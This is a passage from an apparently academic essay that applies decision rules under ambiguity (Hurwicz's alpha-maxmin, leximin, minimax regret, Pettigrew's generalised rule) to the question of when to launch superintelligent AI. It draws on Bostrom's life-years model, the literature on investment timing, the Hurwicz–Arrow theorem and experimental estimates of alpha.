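Given a choice between launching now and in 10, 25 or 50 years, the planner waits 50 years if her alpha is below 0.38, 25 years if it is between 0.38 and 0.88, and 10 years if it is higher. The thresholds depend on how much a shorter wait lowers the best case and raises the worst. Launching in 25 years instead of 50 lowers the best case by 0.132 and raises the worst by 0.214, while launching in 10 years instead of 25 lowers the best case by 0.100 and raises the worst by only 0.013. No alpha favours launching now, because waiting 25 years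 is better in both the best and the worst case. If she may pick any date, the wait falls from 63 years at an alpha of 0 to 25 years at 0.5 and about 15 years from 0.63 upwards.

An optimist waits here because her best case is a late launch after research has made AI safe, while a pessimist hurries because the worst case of a long wait is that some other catastrophe comes first. In ordinary speech, a pessimist about AI and a pessimist about the rest of the world disagree about whether to wait, but alpha does not distinguish between them. A high alpha puts the weight on whichever scenario is worst for a given date, so anyone who recommends a longer wait out of caution is assuming that the worst case comes from AI rather than from waiting.

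### The window for life-years

If the planner counts life-years, alpha has some influence even with Unsolvable on the list, because people enjoy the years before a doomed launch. Take Unsolvable and Easy as the two scenarios and apply the formula from Bostrom, with 40 remaining years of ordinary life and 1,400 years after a successful launch. Both scenarios include the life-years before the launch, and Easy adds the years after it. The score is therefore

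H(T) = 40(1 − e^(−T/40)) + (1 − a) × 1,400e^(−T/40)(1 − 0.02e^(−0.1T))

Adding Hard and Fragile, with their values of p and r, would change nothing. The formula uses the same death rate in every scenario, so these two always fall between Unsolvable and Easy.

Write B for 1,400(1 − a), which is the value of a perfectly safe launch after weighting. Setting the derivative of H to zero gives

e^(−0.1T) = 10(1 − 40/B)

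The best choice is to launch now if the right-hand side is 1 or more, which happens when B is at least 44.4 years, or alpha is at most 0.968. The best choice is never to launch if the right-hand side is zero or negative, which happens when B is 40 years or less, or alpha is at least 34/35 (about 0.9714). The best delay is positive and finite only when alpha is between these two values.

| Alpha | B in years | Best date |
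|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 140 | now |
| 0.968 | 44.8 | now |
| 0.969 | 43.4 | 2 years |
| 0.970 | 42.0 | 7 years |
| 0.971 | 40.6 | 19 years |
| 0.9711 | 40.5 | 22 years |
| 0.9714 | 40.04 | 46 years |
| 0.9715 | 39.9 | never |

The recommendation thus goes from launching now to never launching as alpha rises by 0.3 percentage points. If the society waits one year from today, about 2.5% of people die before the launch and lose the difference between a launch, worth 0.98B, and the 40 years of ordinary life they could otherwise expect. In return, safety work removes about 0.2 percentage points of the transition risk in Easy, which is worth 0.002B. At an alpha of 0.9, waiting loses 2.4 years per person and gains 0.3, so the society should not wait. At 0.97, it loses only 0.03 years and gains 0.08, so waiting a year is better than launching now.

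Because Easy starts with a risk of only 2%, safety work can improve the launch only slightly. Waiting is worthwhile only if launching and never launching are almost equally good, which requires B to be between 40 and 44.4 years. A change of 0.01 in alpha moves B by 14 years, so this interval corresponds to a range of alpha only 0.003 wide.

The upper end of the window, 34/35, is the same as the 97% limit that Bostrom found for the choice between launching now and never launching. They match because alpha again works like a probability, this time the probability of Unsolvable.

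The width of the window between launching now and never launching depends on the size of the prize. Bostrom also considers a launch that extends remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, instead of 1,400. The planner then launches now up to an alpha of 0.26 and never launches from 0.33, so the window is about 0.07 wide. The width also depends on the starting risk in the most hopeful scenario. If that risk is 50% instead of 2%, and the prize is 1,400 years again, the planner waits 9 years at an alpha of 0, 13 years at 0.9, 18 at 0.95 and 40 at 0.97. She now waits at every alpha low enough for her to launch at all, but most of the variation in the delay still comes in the last few hundredths before 34/35, where she stops wanting to launch.

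### Alpha in studies of investment timing

Economists have applied alpha-maxmin expected utility to the timing of investments, where acting is also hard to reverse and waiting may improve the prospects. Schröder (2011), in *Investment under ambiguity with the best and worst in mind*, models an entrepreneur who can pay a fixed cost for a stream of profits whose growth rate is uncertain. Schröder puts alpha on the best case, so the figures here convert it to the weight on the worst. For each unit of current profit, the project is worth

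a/(ρ − μ + k) + (1 − a)/(ρ − μ − k)

where ρ is the discount rate, μ is the central estimate of growth, and growth may be higher or lower than μ by up to k.

In Schröder's numerical example, the discount rate is 10%, the central growth rate is 5% and the investment costs 10. Without ambiguity, the entrepreneur invests once yearly profits reach 0.5. If growth could be anywhere between 1% and 9%, a complete pessimist values the project at 11 times current profits and invests only once they reach 0.9. An entrepreneur with an alpha of 0.9, who puts a weight of one-tenth on the best case, values it at 20 times profits and invests at 0.5, the same threshold as without ambiguity.

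Schröder explains such results by noting that the project's value cannot fall below zero but becomes very large as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. At 9% growth, it is 100 times current profits. The life-years calculation has the same asymmetry between 40 years and 1,400 years, so even an alpha of 0.96 leads to an immediate launch.

So far the entrepreneur has had to invest at once or give up the project. When Schröder allows postponement, he can solve the problem only for complete pessimists and complete optimists. With growth between 3% and 7% and his values for the other parameters, his formula gives an investment threshold of 1.40 for the pessimist and 1.26 for the optimist, compared with 1.32 without ambiguity. Without the option to postpone, the same range of growth rates gives thresholds of 0.70 for the pessimist and 0.30 for the optimist. Allowing postponement shrinks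 the difference because the optimist has higher hopes both for the project and for waiting.

Huang and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, treat the values of alpha between 0 and 1, and in their main example pessimists act sooner. An investor may at any time collect a fixed sum K minus the current price of an asset, so she profits if the price falls before she acts. She knows only a range for the asset's growth rate and another for its volatility. As long as the growth rate cannot be negative, the best policy that she can expect to keep to is to act when the price first falls to

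K × n/(1 + n), where n = αn₁ + (1 − α)n₂

The numbers n₁ and n₂ come from the ends of the two ranges, and n₁ is larger, so the threshold rises with alpha. For example, if K is 100, the discount and growth rates are both 5%, and the volatility is between 20% and 40%, a complete optimist waits until the price has fallen to 38, while a complete pessimist acts at 71. Huang and Yu explain that the pessimist acts sooner because she wants to leave the uncertain environment.

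The two models differ in how acting affects uncertainty. Schröder's entrepreneur pays a known cost for uncertain profits, so pessimism makes him hold back, whereas Huang and Yu's investor gives up an uncertain future for a known payment, so pessimism makes her act. Schröder expects a similar reversal in job search, where optimists wait longer for a better offer. A launch exposes the society to the uncertainty about AI but, if it succeeds, ends the uncertainty about everything else, so neither model alone shows whether pessimism favors an earlier or later launch.

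Schröder obtains the reversal in his own model by making the alternative to investing uncertain too. Abandoning the project may now bring costs, such as penalties for broken contracts, or gains, such as the sale of know-how. If these costs and gains are uncertain enough, a pessimist is more willing to invest than an optimist, because she fears the result of not investing. In his extreme case, a complete pessimist invests even when current profits are zero. This resembles the choice between Hard and Fragile, where the pessimist launches early because she fears the wait. *The worst case for real options* finds that aversion to ambiguity may also speed up investment in the short run if the project has a finite life.

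Braouezec and Joliet (2019), in *Valuing an investment project using no-arbitrage and the alpha-maxmin criteria*, study a case closer to the planner's finite list of scenarios. Their firm can wait before investing and lists three or more scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In their model, alpha-maxmin gives the firm a probability distribution that puts weight on only three or four scenarios. A firm with a long list therefore ignores most of it, much as the launch planner ignores Hard and Fragile when Easy and Nearly Unsolvable give the best and worst outcomes.

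### Plans that the planner later abandons

Schröder leaves the intermediate values of alpha unsolved because an investor who uses them may not carry out her own plan. Suppose each of two successive periods can go well or badly. If the investor judges both periods together, she gives weight alpha to the path on which both go badly, 1 − alpha to the path on which both go well, and none to the mixed paths. If she judges one period at a time, the first two weights become alpha squared and (1 − alpha) squared, and the mixed paths get the rest, which is half the total weight when alpha is 0.5. A date that looks best today can therefore look worse when it is nearer.

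The two calculations agree when alpha is 0 or 1, provided the set of probability distributions is rectangular, which roughly means that any belief about one period can be combined with any belief about the next. The planner's scenarios aren't rectangular because each has a constant hazard, so she doesn't consider a world that is like Fragile for ten years and like Hard afterwards. Her plans can therefore change even when alpha is 1.

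Suppose a planner has an alpha of 0.9 and considers only the Hard and Fragile scenarios. Today she plans to launch in 10 years, which scores 0.461 against 0.459 for 25 years. If the society survives those 10 years, she scores the options again. Launching immediately then has a 0.454 chance of success in Hard and 0.818 in Fragile, for a score of 0.491. Waiting another 15 years offers 0.720 in Hard and 0.583 in Fragile, for a score of 0.597, so she postpones the launch.

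She chose the early date because waiting is dangerous in Fragile, and she has now survived ten years of that danger. A planner with probabilities would not change her plan, because surviving ten years would also make Fragile less probable, and that drop would exactly offset the improvement in Fragile's values. The planner without probabilities has none to revise, so Fragile keeps its full influence on her choice.

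Huang and Yu address this problem with consistent planning, which the economist Robert Strotz proposed in 1955. The planner treats her future selves as separate players who will each do what seems best at the time, and chooses her best action today given what they will do. A policy is an equilibrium if no later self has a reason to depart from it. To find one, Huang and Yu start from any policy, check at each point whether stopping beats continuing under that policy, revise the policy accordingly, and repeat. They prove that in their setting the revisions always converge to an equilibrium. There may be several equilibria, and in one of their examples none is best in every situation.

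With only four launch dates, the planner can find the equilibrium by working backwards. In year 25, launching immediately has a worst value of 0.742 and a best value of 0.914, while waiting until year 50 has a worst value of 0.461 and a best value of 0.881. Launching is better on both values, so a planner still waiting in year 25 will launch then, whatever her alpha. In year 10, she therefore chooses between launching at once and waiting until year 25, and the switching formula shows that she waits if alpha is above 0.43. If alpha is lower, today's planner is choosing between launching now and launching in year 10, and she prefers year 10 only if alpha is above 0.21.

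| Alpha | Date she would choose if she could bind her successors | Date of the launch in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.21 | 50 years | now |
| 0.21 to 0.38 | 50 years | 10 years |
| 0.38 to 0.43 | 25 years | 10 years |
| 0.43 to 0.88 | 25 years | 25 years |
| above 0.88 | 10 years | 25 years |

The most optimistic planners would like the longest wait but launch today because they foresee that their successors would launch too soon for the wait to be worthwhile. More pessimism shortens the wait if a planner can bind her successors, but lengthens it in the equilibrium where she cannot. A recommendation based on alpha therefore depends on whether the society can commit to a date decades ahead.

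A planner who ignores the problem may instead keep postponing the launch. If the list contains Nearly Unsolvable, Hard, Fragile and Easy and any date is allowed, a planner with an alpha of 0.9 will at first choose year 106. If the society survives to year 50 and she scores the dates again, she will choose year 145. In year 100 she will choose year 186, and she will not launch until year 236. Each time, the danger of waiting in Fragile has receded by as many years as the society has survived. She will not postpone the launch if alpha is below 0.84, because the planned date then depends only on Nearly Unsolvable and Easy, which have the same hazard.

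Bostrom describes two other ways a pause could turn into endless postponement. People may dread an imminent risk much more than a distant one and decide "not today" whenever the date arrives. Or a new cohort, young and healthy enough to gain from waiting, may always take over before the old one launches. He thinks competition among developers would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing. Such an actor could also choose T with the freedom assumed in these models.

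## Can any rule avoid the faults of both remedies?

Leximin and Hurwicz's rule have opposite faults. Leximin's choice can change when the planner splits a scenario in two. Hurwicz's rule is unaffected by splits, but it uses only the worst and best values, so it can rank a launch date equal to another that dominates it. A theorem that Hurwicz proved in 1951 and later published with Arrow helps show what a rule without either fault would have to give up.

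### Why only the extremes matter

In *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a simplified version of the theorem. It places four conditions on the planner's ranking of her options:

- Structure: every option ranks level with itself, and if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
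- Weak dominance: an option that is at least as good as another in every scenario ranks at least as high, and one that is better in every scenario ranks higher.
- Symmetry: it makes no difference which scenario carries which value, so two options with the same values in a different order rank level.
- Merging: if neither of two options distinguishes between two scenarios, treating those scenarios as one does not change how the options rank.

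A planner who accepts all four must be indifferent between any two options with the same worst value and the same best value. She must also prefer one option to another if both its worst and its best value are higher.

An example with two launch dates and two scenarios shows why. In Slow, an early launch is certain to fail, but research gives a late launch a 90% chance of success. In Perilous, an early launch has a 90% chance of success, but another catastrophe is certain to come before the late date. Early is worth 0 in Slow and 0.9 in Perilous, and Late is worth 0.9 in Slow and 0 in Perilous, so by symmetry they rank equally.

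Now the planner divides Perilous according to whether the AI has a hidden flaw that a final round of tests would catch. An early launch that includes the tests does equally well with or without the flaw, and a late launch is doomed in both cases. Since each option has the same outcome in both versions of Perilous, merging implies that Early and Late still rank equally. The planner then thinks of another option, Untested, an early launch without the final tests.

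| Option | Slow | Perilous, flaw | Perilous, no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Late | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Untested | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Untested has the same values as Late in a different order, so by symmetry the two are level. Early is also level with Late, so by the structure condition it is level with Untested. The planner must therefore be indifferent to whether anyone carries out the tests.

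Suppose that partial testing would give an early launch a chance x, between 0 and 0.9, if the flaw exists. Weak dominance ranks this option no lower than Untested and no higher than Early. Untested and Early rank equally, so partial testing ranks equally with both, whatever the middle value x is. The same argument works for any worst value m and best value M in place of 0 and 0.9.

The other half of the theorem follows because the middle value does not matter. An option worth m, n and M therefore ranks level with one worth m, m and M. If another option has a higher worst value and a higher best value, the planner can lower its middle value to its worst without changing its rank. It is then better than the option worth m, m and M in every scenario, so it ranks higher.

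With Unsolvable on the list, all four dates have the same worst value. Anyone who accepts the four conditions must then rank an immediate launch, which has the highest best value, at least as high as the other three dates. A planner who accepts them therefore cannot prefer any delay to launching immediately, even though each condition sounds harmless and none is about optimism.

Maxmin and maximax also meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not single out Hurwicz's formula. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) includes another rule that meets them, which compares worst values and breaks ties by best values. When Unsolvable makes the worst values tie, this rule selects an immediate launch, even though it sounds as cautious as leximin.

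The planner can't avoid these faults by abandoning her list of scenarios either. Ben Larbi and colleagues study a chooser who knows only which outcomes each option could have. Under their main condition, she sets aside an outcome that two options share and compares the rest. If every remaining outcome of one option is at least as good as every remaining outcome of the other, the first option ranks at least as high. Suppose one date could be worth 0 or 0.9, and a second could be worth 0, 0.5 or 0.9. Setting aside the 0 leaves 0.9 against 0.5 and 0.9, so the first date ranks at least as high. Setting aside the 0.9 leaves 0 against 0 and 0.5, so the second date ranks at least as high. The two dates therefore tie, and the middle value again makes no difference, even without any splitting.

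*Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) credits Nehring and Puppe with a similar result from a weaker condition, that the preference between two outcomes should not depend on which others accompany them. Ben Larbi and colleagues point out that this condition alone is too weak, because it also allows a rule that picks whichever option has the most possible outcomes. Nehring and Puppe exclude such rules by also requiring continuity.

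### The conflict with dominance

Early is better than Untested if the flaw exists and equally good otherwise. Most people would therefore prefer Early, on the principle of strong dominance, which says that one option ranks above another if it is better in some scenario and worse in none. But the four conditions require Early and Untested to rank equally. No ranking can satisfy strong dominance as well as structure, symmetry and merging, which is why Pettigrew warns that Hurwicz's conditions "sail very close to inconsistency".

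Gustafsson proves the same conflict using one more condition, that adding an option to the menu does not change how the others rank. Merging applies to Early and Late before the planner has thought of Untested, and he makes explicit the assumption that their ranking stays the same when Untested is added. He also argues that anyone who accepts weak dominance has the same reason to accept strong dominance, because an option that is better in some scenario and worse in none has an advantage and no disadvantage.

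Equal weights are sensitive to splitting, which the economist Ken Binmore considers a fatal objection because he regards merging as indispensable. Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule has the same fault, so the objection would rule them all out. By contrast, the review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* treats the theorem as a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule.

Neither conclusion follows from the mathematics alone. If a planner gives up merging, her launch date may depend on how finely she described the dangers, whereas if she gives up strong dominance, she has no reason to run tests that might save everyone and cannot make the launch worse. Giving up strong dominance seems worse in the launch problem, because she knows what the tests would do even though she has no probability for the flaw.

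### What each rule gives up

In an early comparison of this kind, the mathematician John Milnor tested equal weights, maxmin, Hurwicz's rule and Savage's minimax regret against a list of conditions. His memorandum, *Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951), was published as a book chapter in 1954. All four rules ignore how options and scenarios are labelled, and all prefer an option that is better in every scenario. Equal weights fail the merging condition. Maxmin and Hurwicz's rule fail the condition that adding the same bonus to every option in one scenario should leave the ranking unchanged.

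Hurwicz's rule can also make a coin toss between two dates worse than either date, although the coin can only select one of them. Suppose the planner adds Unsolvable to Slow and the undivided Perilous. Early and Late each score 0.9(1 − alpha), so the rule ranks them equally. If she tosses a fair coin between them, the expected value is 0.45 in Slow, 0.45 in Perilous and 0 in Unsolvable, so the toss scores only half as much as either date. According to Maskin, if we add to Milnor's conditions for Hurwicz's rule the condition that mixing equally good options never makes things worse, only maxmin satisfies them all.

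Minimax regret chooses the date whose largest regret is smallest. A date's regret in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best date available in that scenario. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* lists minimax regret, maxmin and expected value as the three most prominent ways of choosing among undominated options. The regrets in the running example are as follows.

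| Launch date | Unsolvable | Hard | Fragile | Easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 0.738 | 0 | 0 | 0.738 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0.393 | 0.094 | 0.007 | 0.393 |
| 25 years | 0 | 0.132 | 0.268 | 0.030 | 0.268 |
| 50 years | 0 | 0 | 0.482 | 0.075 | 0.482 |

The rule chooses 25 years. A scenario that no date can improve, such as Unsolvable, doesn't affect the choice because no date causes any regret in it. Splitting a scenario has no effect either, because a copy cannot change the largest regret.

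But the regrets depend on which dates are available. If a launch in 50 years became impossible, the best available value in Hard would drop from 0.838 to 0.706. The largest regret for 10 years would then be 0.261, just below the 0.268 for 25 years, so the rule would switch from 25 years to 10, even though it had not chosen the lost option. If the planner may pick any date, the rule chooses one just before year 20. Minimax regret also violates strong dominance. A worse version of the 25-year plan, worth 0.65 instead of 0.706 in Hard, would still have its largest regret in Fragile, so it would tie with the original.

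The next table shows which conditions each rule meets, following a note by Gustafsson, and which date each rule chooses when Unsolvable is on the list.

| Rule | Strong dominance | Merging | Transitivity | Same ranking on every menu | Date chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | no | yes | yes | yes | all tie |
| Hurwicz's rule, alpha below 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | now |
| Leximin | yes | no | yes | yes | 10 years |
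| Equal weights | yes | no | yes | yes | 25 years |
| Protective criterion | yes | yes | no | yes | 10 years |
| Minimax regret | no | yes | yes | no | 25 years |

Manski's proposal to discard dominated options before applying a rule does not avoid the conflict. Combined with Hurwicz's rule, it rejects Untested whenever Early is available. If the planner has only Late and Untested, neither dominates the other and they tie. Adding Early rules out Untested but leaves Late as good as any other option, so the ranking of Late and Untested depends on whether Early is available.

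### Which condition to drop

Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, give up the transitivity of indifference. The planner may then rank Early level with Late, and Late level with Untested, while still preferring Early to Untested. They require that her choice not depend on how she describes the states, and they show that such rules are incompatible with personal probabilities. Their rules restore dominance but little of the middle values' influence, because the best and worst outcomes come first and everything else has only a second-order effect. A planner whose dates all have the same worst case would probably still launch early for a small gain in the best case.

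The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviews the conditions in a blog post, *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*. He notes that Lara Buchak has defended violations of strong dominance by risk-averse people, and that Amartya Sen has defended polite people whose preferences depend on which options are available. Neither defence removes the difficulty, because Gustafsson's result does not depend on what the chooser values. Someone who cares only about immediate pleasure, and not about risk or manners, still cannot meet all the conditions, and neither can a planner who cares only about the chance of a secured future.

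The remaining option is to give up merging. Schwarz grants that this need not be terrible, provided that there is a privileged way to divide the scenarios. But he doubts Gustafsson's suggestion of dividing states by the outcomes of all possible options. Suppose a person has seen 1,000 ravens, all of them black, and may bet on whether the next one will be black. There are more ways for it to be some other colour, so equal weights on finely divided states would favour betting against black. The launch problem has a similar difficulty, because an AI can probably fail in many more distinguishable ways than it can succeed. Equal weights on a sufficiently fine list of scenarios would make failure look almost certain, whatever safety researchers had learned.

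Roger White proposes a better division, which gives two states equal probability only if the evidence is neutral between them. Schwarz finds this acceptable, but points out that it tells the planner to adopt degrees of belief and then maximise expected value, so it is no longer a rule for choosing without probabilities.

He himself thinks every rule that does without degrees of belief is terrible. He imagines a bet on a discarded plastic bag. If the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials in green ink, you pay a penny, and otherwise you receive a million pounds. Maxmin and leximin both reject the bet. Hurwicz's rule accepts it for almost any alpha but does badly if we reverse the bet. With an alpha of 0.5, it would accept a bet in which you receive a million pounds if the tetrahedron is there and pay 100,000 pounds if it is not.

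These examples are persuasive because everyone is nearly certain that there is no tetrahedron in the bag. They show that a person with good grounds for a probability should use it, but not that the planner has such grounds for Hard or Fragile. If she made up a precise probability to satisfy a theorem, it would be no better supported than a weight. Still, the examples suggest that she should use whatever she knows, even if that is only a rough limit on how likely a scenario is.

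### Weighting every rank

A reader who commented on Pettigrew's post drew a similar moral from the theorem: without probabilities, there is no principled way to weight the middle values. Pettigrew himself came to think that looking only at the extremes is too restrictive. In *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, he puts a weight on every rank from worst to best. If v₁ is a date's worst value, v₂ its second-worst, and so on up to its best value vₙ, its score is

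H(T) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. Hurwicz's rule is the special case in which only the worst and best ranks have any weight. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* also discusses such a rule, under the name OWA, for ordered weighted averaging.

The proof in Pettigrew's post shows how a planner could find her weights. She asks what value, guaranteed in all four scenarios, would be as good as an option worth 1 in one scenario and 0 in the other three. If she answers 0.1, the best rank has a weight of 0.1. If she answers 0.3 for an option worth 1 in two scenarios, the second-best rank has a weight of 0.2, the difference between the two answers. If her answer for three scenarios is 0.6, the third rank has a weight of 0.3, which leaves 0.4 for the worst rank. With these moderately pessimistic weights and Unsolvable on the list, the four dates score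 as follows.

| Launch date | 0.4 × worst | 0.3 × second-worst | 0.2 × third-worst | 0.1 × best | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 0.030 | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.268 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.352 |
| 25 years | 0 | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.095 | 0.366 |
| 50 years | 0 | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.090 | 0.323 |

The generalised rule ranks waiting 25 years first, whereas Hurwicz's rule favours launching now and leximin favours waiting 10 years. Leximin ranks 10 years above 25 because its second-worst value is slightly higher. The generalised rule also counts this advantage, but it is outweighed by the 25-year option's lead of 0.100 in the third-worst value.

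The rule picks 25 years for any weights that fall from worst to best, as long as the second-worst rank has less than five times the weight of the third-worst. It still picks 25 years when Nearly Unsolvable replaces Unsolvable, which raises every score by less than 0.01 and means the worst values are no longer exactly equal. If no rank has a weight of zero, the rule also satisfies strong dominance, so it prefers Early to Untested.

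One of the conditions from which Pettigrew derives the rule is too strong as he words it. He requires that if A is as good as B and C is as good as D, then the sum of A and C, scenario by scenario, is as good as the sum of B and D. Suppose there are two scenarios, and the rule gives a weight of 0.6 to an option's worst value and 0.4 to its best. An option worth 0 in the first scenario and 1 in the second is then as good as a sure 0.4, and so is an option worth 1 in the first and 0 in the second. These two options add up to a sure 1, while two sure values of 0.4 add up to a sure 0.8, so the condition implies that a sure 1 is as good as a sure 0.8. Only equal weights avoid this absurdity. However, Pettigrew's proof adds only options that rank the scenarios in the same order, and the theorem holds if the condition is limited to those.

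The rule gives up merging. It ranks Early and Late equally when there are two scenarios, but splitting Perilous gives Early two good values and Late two bad ones, so Early then ranks higher. Splitting also affects the running example. If the planner splits Fragile into two identical scenarios and keeps the same pattern of weights, in the proportions 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the rule now chooses 10 years, with a score of 0.386 against 0.359 for 25. Leximin would have kept its answer here, although it is sensitive to splitting in other cases. The generalised rule does not specify how the weights for five scenarios should relate to those for four, so the planner has to decide that separately.

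A scenario that no date can affect may also change the ranking of dates, which does not happen under leximin. With weights of 0.8, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, the rule chooses 25 years when Unsolvable is on the list, and 10 years if the planner replaces Unsolvable with a scenario in which every date is perfectly safe. The other three scenarios keep their values but move down one rank, so the weight of 0.8 falls on the lowest of them.

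The weights add up to 1, as probabilities do, but they belong to ranks, not scenarios. For a launch now or in 10 years, Hard has the second-worst value and gets a weight of 0.3, while Fragile gets 0.2. For a launch in 25 or 50 years, these two weights are swapped. A probability would stay with its scenario whatever the date. If Hard had a fixed probability of 0.3 and Fragile 0.2, with 0.4 on Unsolvable and 0.1 on Easy, expected value would be highest for a launch in 25 years, at 0.393, compared with 0.385 for 50 years. If Hard and Fragile exchanged probabilities, it would be highest for 10 years, at 0.368, compared with 0.366 for 25 years.

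The two approaches are nevertheless closely related. There are 24 ways to assign the numbers 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the four scenarios as probabilities. A date's expected value is lowest when the largest number goes to its worst scenario, the next largest to its second-worst, and so on, which is how the generalised rule weights them. With falling weights, the rule is therefore the same as maxmin applied to expected values over those 24 distributions. None of them gives Unsolvable a probability above 40%. A planner who says her weights express caution and not belief will still choose the same dates as someone who has limited the probability of doom to 40%.

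## Can a value of alpha be justified or measured?

Caution and belief are just as hard to tell apart under Hurwicz's rule. Suppose someone gives a launch date a score of 0.098. She may think the chance of a secured future could be anything from 0 to 0.98 and have an alpha of 0.9, or she may think it could be anything from 0 to 0.196 and have an alpha of 0.5. An observer who knows only the score cannot tell whether it is low because she puts most of the weight on the worst case or because her best case is poor.

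### One set of choices, several alphas

Observing more choices does not always help. Suppose a prize depends on whether researchers solve a certain safety problem by 2040. A bettor values a bet on success as highly as a known 40% chance of the prize, and she values a bet on failure equally highly. If she thinks the probability of success is between l and u, and a again stands for alpha, the first bet is worth al + (1 − a)u to her and the second is worth a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − l). The two values add up to

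1 − (2a − 1)(u − l)

The bets therefore determine the product of her pessimism, 2a − 1, and the width of her range, but not either factor alone. Here the values of the bets add up to 0.8, so the product is 0.2, and at least three descriptions of her fit that product.

| Alpha | Range for the probability of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% to 60% |
| 0.75 | 30% to 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% to 100% |

Bets on this question cannot distinguish a complete pessimist who knows a good deal from a mild pessimist who knows nothing. The same bets fit more than one combination of alpha and beliefs, which Hartmann (2021) describes as a well-known feature of alpha-maxmin expected utility. This matters when someone applies the alpha to another problem. With Nearly Unsolvable on the planner's list, an alpha of 0.6 leads to a launch in 10 years and an alpha of 1 to a launch in 50.

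It also matters once new evidence arrives. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq show that standard rules for updating can be ill-defined in the basic alpha-maxmin model, as the bettor's case illustrates. Suppose she gets a result that is twice as likely if the researchers will succeed as if they will fail. Updating each probability in the range from 40% to 60% moves the range to 57% to 75%, so the complete pessimist now values the bet on success at 0.57. The range from 0% to 100% doesn't change, because evidence can't move a probability of 0 or 1, so the mild pessimist still values the bet at 0.40.

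### What the axioms have to assume

In 2004, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci tried to infer the set of distributions from a person's choices. They count one option as unambiguously better than another if it stays better when both are mixed with any third option in any proportion. The set contains the distributions that explain these comparisons. For the bettor, this method gives a range of 40% to 60% and therefore an alpha of 1, even if her actual alpha is 0.75 and her actual range is wider.

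Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) prove in *The [alpha]-MEU model* that, with finitely many states, an alpha-maxmin preference satisfies the 2004 axioms only if alpha is 0 or 1. They also give an example with infinitely many states in which the axioms can hold. A planner with four scenarios has finitely many states, so she cannot use these axioms to justify an alpha of 0.9.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2015), in *Hurwicz expected utility and subjective sources*, fix the set of probability distributions in advance. Bleichrodt, Grant and Yang (2023), in *Testing Hurwicz Expected Utility*, explain that the person in this theory has exact probabilities for certain "ideal" events and behaves as if she were completely ignorant of everything these do not settle. Her set contains every distribution that agrees with the ideal probabilities. Because the set is fixed, the same choices cannot also be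 explained by a higher alpha and a narrower set, so her choices determine alpha uniquely. But the theory requires an infinite state space with ideal events that she can divide as finely as she likes, such as the places where a spinning pointer might stop.

If the planner met these conditions and the pointer gave her no information about Hard, a bet on Hard would be worth 1 − alpha to her. She could find her alpha by asking herself which known chance of the same prize is as good as the bet. An answer of 20% would mean an alpha of 0.8. But if she actually thought Hard had a probability of at most one half, the same answer would mean an alpha of 0.6. The theory's assumption that she is completely ignorant about Hard rules out this second reading.

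Another way to find the set requires an endless series of similar trials. A person could bet on the long-run frequency of success, and her bets would show which frequencies she takes seriously. This method can't be used for a society's first superintelligent system, because that system is launched only once.

A third approach uses two rankings. Frick and colleagues start with a partial ranking, which covers only the comparisons on which all the distributions agree, and extend it to every pair. Bardier and colleagues do the same with their scout's ranking by floor and ceiling. In their result, the partial ranking determines the set of distributions and the extension determines alpha, which is unique as long as the partial ranking leaves some pair unranked. An observer who has only the full ranking must assume a value of alpha to recover the partial one.

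This approach suits a planner better than an experimenter, because the planner can say which comparisons she is sure of. Comparing the launch dates would not help her much, however, because she has no firm ranking of any two of them when Nearly Unsolvable is among the scenarios. She would have to use comparisons she is sure of between other, hypothetical options.

### Estimates from experiments

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, estimated alpha from the answers of 2,991 people in a representative panel of the US population. Each person chose between two boxes of 100 purple and orange balls and could win $15 by drawing a purple ball from the chosen box. At first, one box held 50 balls of each colour, and the other held the colours in unknown proportions. The researchers then reduced the number of purple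 balls in the known box if the respondent had preferred it, and increased the number if she had preferred the unknown box. After at most four rounds, they knew approximately what known chance of winning she considered as good as a draw from the unknown box.

Two further sets of questions used ten colours, with either one or nine of them winning. On average, respondents treated the unknown box as equal to a known chance of 24% when one colour in ten won, 48% when one in two won, and 71% when nine in ten won.

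To get alpha from these answers, Dimmock and colleagues assume that people have a reference probability π, which is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 here, and a confidence of 1 − δ in it. They then consider every probability from (1 − δ)π to (1 − δ)π + δ. Hurwicz's weighting of the two ends gives a matching chance of

m = (1 − δ)π + (1 − a)δ

This is a straight line in π. The fitted line has a slope of 0.596 and an intercept of 0.177, so δ is 0.404 and alpha is 1 − 0.177/0.404, or 0.56. The typical respondent is therefore only slightly pessimistic. For the one-in-ten bet, her range runs from 6% to 46%. It extends much further above 10% than below it, which explains why 60% of respondents preferred the unknown box for that bet.

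The questions with different numbers of winning colours also test the assumed shape of the range. The slope would be 1 if the range were centred on the reference probability and 0 under complete ignorance, but the answers fit neither case. They don't fit maxmin or maxmax either, because the estimated alpha is far from both 1 and 0.

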